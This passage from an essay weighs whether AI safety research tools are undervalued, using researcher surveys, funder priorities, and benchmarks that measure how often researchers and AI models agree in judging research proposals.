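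Individual answers varied widely. One respondent spent 70–75% of their interpretability time coding and debugging, while another spent 60% of their time thinking alone. By the earlier speedup formula, a library that doubled coding speed would make the first person's research about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast, but would make research only 1.03 times as fast for someone who codes for 5% of the week. These two people could disagree about whether the library was worth building even if both reported their own experience accurately.

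Respondents often spent little time on the activities they valued most. One considered discussing ideas their most valuable activity but spent less than 2% of their time on it. The survey's organisers also described some possible tools and told respondents to assume they worked. Many strongly agreed that it would help to have an AI version of their favourite alignment researchers give feedback on drafts. Respondents showed less interest in an imitation forum with AI-written posts.

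A library could ease some of the bottlenecks they described, such as the slowness of coding up a new idea, but not others. One person's biggest problem was not knowing whether an idea was good or worth sharing. Another found it very hard to think of experiments that would advance theory rather than stand in for a harder question. A third suspected that the real bottleneck was understanding the half-formed ideas of a few people who knew what they were doing. This is close to Wentworth's view that coding is rarely the hard part.

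The survey is now mostly useful as a record of how much researchers' needs differ. Its organisers asked about tools to build with GPT-3, and commercial models can now do much of what respondents wanted, including summarising papers and writing experiment code.

Fabian Degen, a master's student who helped build TransformerLens 3.0, asked about software more directly in a 2026 survey that took about five minutes. It asked for respondents' field, experience and workplace, and then which open-source tools they wished existed. To prompt ideas, Degen asked what they kept having to write again, which features their current tools lacked, and which experiments they couldn't run at all. The survey closed on September 1, and Degen planned to publish a list of the requested projects, broken down by field and seniority. The results do not seem to have been published by early December.

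Degen mainly wanted to help people trying to enter the field. Many of them can't get a fellowship or a mentor, and without one they can easily spend months on something nobody needs. A list of tools that experienced researchers want would let them draw on those researchers' judgment about what to build. Degen accepts that an inexperienced builder may still build the tool badly, but thinks an imperfect tool is better if it starts from a good idea rather than an untested one. Degen also expected many requests to be for new features in existing tools, where the maintainers could check the quality.

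This is a reasonable answer to part of Wentworth's objection, and it explains why newcomers and senior researchers might judge the same project differently. A student whose alternative is an unsupervised project of doubtful value gives up little by building a tool, while a senior researcher may give up a good paper. The student also gets something to show employers even if few people use the tool, though a funder interested only in research would give that benefit less weight.

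Adding a tool to a wish list takes little effort, though, so a researcher may ask for one that would save only an hour a year. Asking researchers how many hours they lost last month for lack of the tool, and what they used instead, would be more informative. The second answer would help estimate the quality of the substitute, which is the most uncertain number in the break-even example.

### What funders' choices reveal

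Open Philanthropy (2025), one of the field's largest funders, described 21 research areas in its request for technical safety proposals. It starred its favourites, including jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, and put a dagger beside areas where it would set a high bar. Applicants can learn from this list which problems the funder cares about, but much less about whether it would rather pay for a paper on jailbreaks or for software that ten other groups could use to study them.

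When MATS interviewed funders of independent researchers, the funders thought there were plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals in a few established directions and fewer speculative new ones. This should favour tools, because a library for a popular method fits an established direction almost by definition. Building one is also risky, because it loses much of its value if the method goes out of favour, as sparse autoencoders did.

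Grants are stronger evidence of what funders value than stated preferences are. Donors paid for the upkeep of TransformerLens, and the British government pays for much of the work on Inspect. But a list of grants doesn't include rejected proposals. A funder that supports five tools and five theory projects may be treating the two alike, or it may have rejected two tool proposals and fifty theory proposals.

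### How often researchers agree about proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge safety research, which first required measuring how often experienced researchers agree with one another. Baig, Joren and Benton started with 93 proposals that staff at Anthropic, Redwood Research and UK AISI had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer them. After several rounds of selection, 135 proposals remained, three for each of 45 questions.

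Ten researchers from MATS and Constellation, an AI safety research centre, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They had six months to four years of experience. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from an AI model, and 5 meant an idea at the level of a full-time alignment researcher. Four people judged each set of three proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

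Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of the other pair, so two people who had persuaded each other couldn't inflate the result. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, the preferences of researchers who reported strong confidence matched the other pair's 68% of the time. But discussion didn't improve agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards when all confidence levels were included. The 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

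Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that people are bad judges. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *p*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Agreement of 68% then corresponds to researchers who are right 80% of the time, and agreement of 53% to researchers who are right about 62% of the time. A funder could do quite well relying on the more accurate researchers, and could get some use out of the less accurate ones by averaging many of their judgments. The calculation fails if researchers share a prejudice, because they would then agree even when they are wrong. Ten people from two closely connected institutions could well share one, for instance about whether infrastructure counts as real research.

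For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. A stricter measure, limited to people who had scored both proposals, found 83% agreement but covered only 50 of the pairs. Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 preferred answers, so the benchmark mostly reflects three people's taste, checked against the others.

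The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as chance. One reason was that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, which the researchers had been told to ignore. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The comparison also favoured people somewhat, because only they could discuss their answers.

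Skill at other work didn't seem to carry over. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, which makes the models hard to rank. Someone choosing which tool to build shouldn't yet rely on a model's opinion of the proposal.

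People's opinions can be unreliable too. In an informal trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40 proposals with an AI model, picked the two they thought best, and entered them in the real selection for Anthropic's fellowship programme without revealing that a model had written them. The selectors ranked one 37th of 74 and the other last, so their taste clearly differed from the team's.

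*TASTE* did not compare tooling with other kinds of project, or one group's taste with another's. All ten judges were researchers who ran experiments. Theorists, funders and company engineers might agree with these judges more or less often than the judges agreed with each other.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

An AI model summarized 129 disagreements from the researchers' recorded discussions and sorted them by main cause, so the share for each cause is approximate.

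| Main cause | Share | Type of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about results, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% | Facts |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Mostly values |
| One person misread the proposal | 17% | Misunderstanding |
| One person didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Facts |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Misunderstanding |
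| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Misunderstanding |
| Other | 19% | Unclear |

About a third of the disagreements were about facts, and over a quarter were misunderstandings that a clearer proposal might have prevented. Only about a fifth came from different priorities. If disagreements about tools are similar, better information should reduce many of them.

Some apparent disagreements about values are partly about facts. A theorist may put little weight on faster experiments because they predict that we won't learn much about more dangerous models from experiments on current ones. An experimenter with the same values could predict the opposite. A purer disagreement about values would be over whether to prefer a small, certain benefit to many researchers or a small chance of solving a central problem.

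Settling the facts first could make the argument about priorities unnecessary, at least for a tool with many users and poor substitutes. In the earlier table, a tool with 200 users has a leverage of 26 if 60% of them would otherwise have had a moderately good substitute, and 2.6 if all of them would have had a very good one. If a reviewer thinks the research the tool speeds up is worth only a fifth as much per hour as the builder's own, these figures fall to 5.2 and 0.52. The reviewer should still support the tool in the first case but oppose it in the second.

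Baig and colleagues describe two researchers who disagreed about a proposal to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model. One preferred it because it was a simple, foundational first step. The other disliked its lack of novelty and preferred a different idea. They discussed it and understood each other's reasons, but kept their preferences. Many arguments about tooling resemble this one. A tool is often a foundational step with little novelty, so a funder who sent a tooling proposal to these two researchers could expect much the same split.

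### Does the scoring favour findings over tools?

The scoring guide in *TASTE* may put tools at a disadvantage, although Baig and colleagues didn't test this. Researchers had to imagine choosing projects for two fellows working for four months. The guide described a top-scoring idea as one that would make a good post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. A finding can be complete when the post appears, whereas most of a tool's benefit comes later, when other people use it. By then the fellows may have left, and the guide didn't cover who would maintain their work.

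The format of the proposals supports the same conclusion. Each had to begin with a problem and research questions, and the model that wrote the proposals had instructions to make the questions pointed and conversational. A proposal to build a better log viewer would look odd in this format even if hundreds of people needed one.

There is also a hint in the scores that researchers may be less drawn to standard infrastructure. Baig and colleagues had five AI models rate which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more tractable. The researchers tended to prefer proposals that the models considered less tractable and more novel (correlations for novelty were between 0.36 and 0.51), while standard infrastructure is usually easy to finish and not very novel. But the models were poor judges overall, and the 92 pairs may have included few tooling proposals.

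However, the guide didn't exclude tools. The model's instructions mentioned building "infrastructure, tooling, or systems that enable future work", and a tool was an acceptable deliverable. Under the scoring guide, researchers also didn't need to worry much if an idea wouldn't quite fit into four months. Petri began in Anthropic's fellowship programme, so the format can produce an important tool. Any bias is probably more against maintenance and general-purpose libraries than against a new tool that can demonstrate an interesting result straight away.

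Other ways of scoring taste could have the opposite bias. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) treats a project as a better choice if its paper gains citations faster. Models were bad at predicting this, and Mahajan and colleagues suspect that citation speed is a flawed measure. It would probably overrate tools, because scientists cite methods papers heavily. Whether a study finds that researchers undervalue tools could therefore depend on whether it scores projects by citations or by how good a blog post they would make.

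### What a direct test would look like

A direct test would start with real proposals for tools and other safety projects, including rejected ones, rewritten to the same length with names removed. Company interpretability researchers, independent researchers, theorists, newcomers and funders would compare the proposals two at a time. They would also estimate how many people would use each tool after a year, what those people would use otherwise, and how much time the tool would save them. These estimates would show whether people who disagreed about a tool expected different results or wanted different things.

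The judges would then choose again, this time all assuming the same facts, such as 50 users, a moderately good substitute and a 10% time saving. Any remaining disagreement would be mostly about values. If theorists and experimenters agreed much more than before, their original dispute was mainly about facts, and better data on users and substitutes would be worth collecting.

Such a test would need to be larger than *TASTE*. Distinguishing 60% agreement from the 50% expected by chance, with reasonable confidence, takes about 200 independent comparisons. With five groups and two judges per comparison, that makes 2,000 judgments. At 20 minutes each and $150 an hour, they would cost about $100,000, roughly the cost of employing a maintainer for a year. A large funder could afford this, though finding enough theorists with the time might be difficult.

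Agreement would still not show that the estimates were right. To test them, the organisers would have to follow the projects for a year or two and compare the estimates with what happened. They could easily check how many people used each tool, but it would be harder to tell what researchers would have used without it. Rejected proposals would help with this, because the organisers could see whether someone else built the tool anyway and what researchers used in the meantime.

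*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores taste by results instead of opinions, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. A person or model designs the experiments and interprets the results, but the same coding agent always runs the experiments, so differences in programming skill don't affect the score. A researcher who reaches an expert's result with half the computing power counts as having twice the taste. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times the human baseline, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The baseline for each problem was the best attempt among at least two experts.

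This looks like the opposite of the result in *TASTE*, but the tasks are different. Sherburn gave everyone the problem, whereas the judges in *TASTE* had to decide which problems were worth working on. Models may be good at pursuing a question but poor at choosing one. They may also look worse in *TASTE* because they are judged against other people's opinions, which are noisy.

A version for tools could have experts rank ten libraries by how much they expect each to help, and have coding agents attempt the same research tasks with and without each one. The organisers could check the ranking against the measured savings in time and computing power within weeks, and agents are cheap enough to repeat the tasks many times. But a library that helps an agent may do little for a person. The organisers would also have to choose the tasks in advance, so the test would miss a tool whose main value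 was to let researchers ask a question nobody had thought to include.
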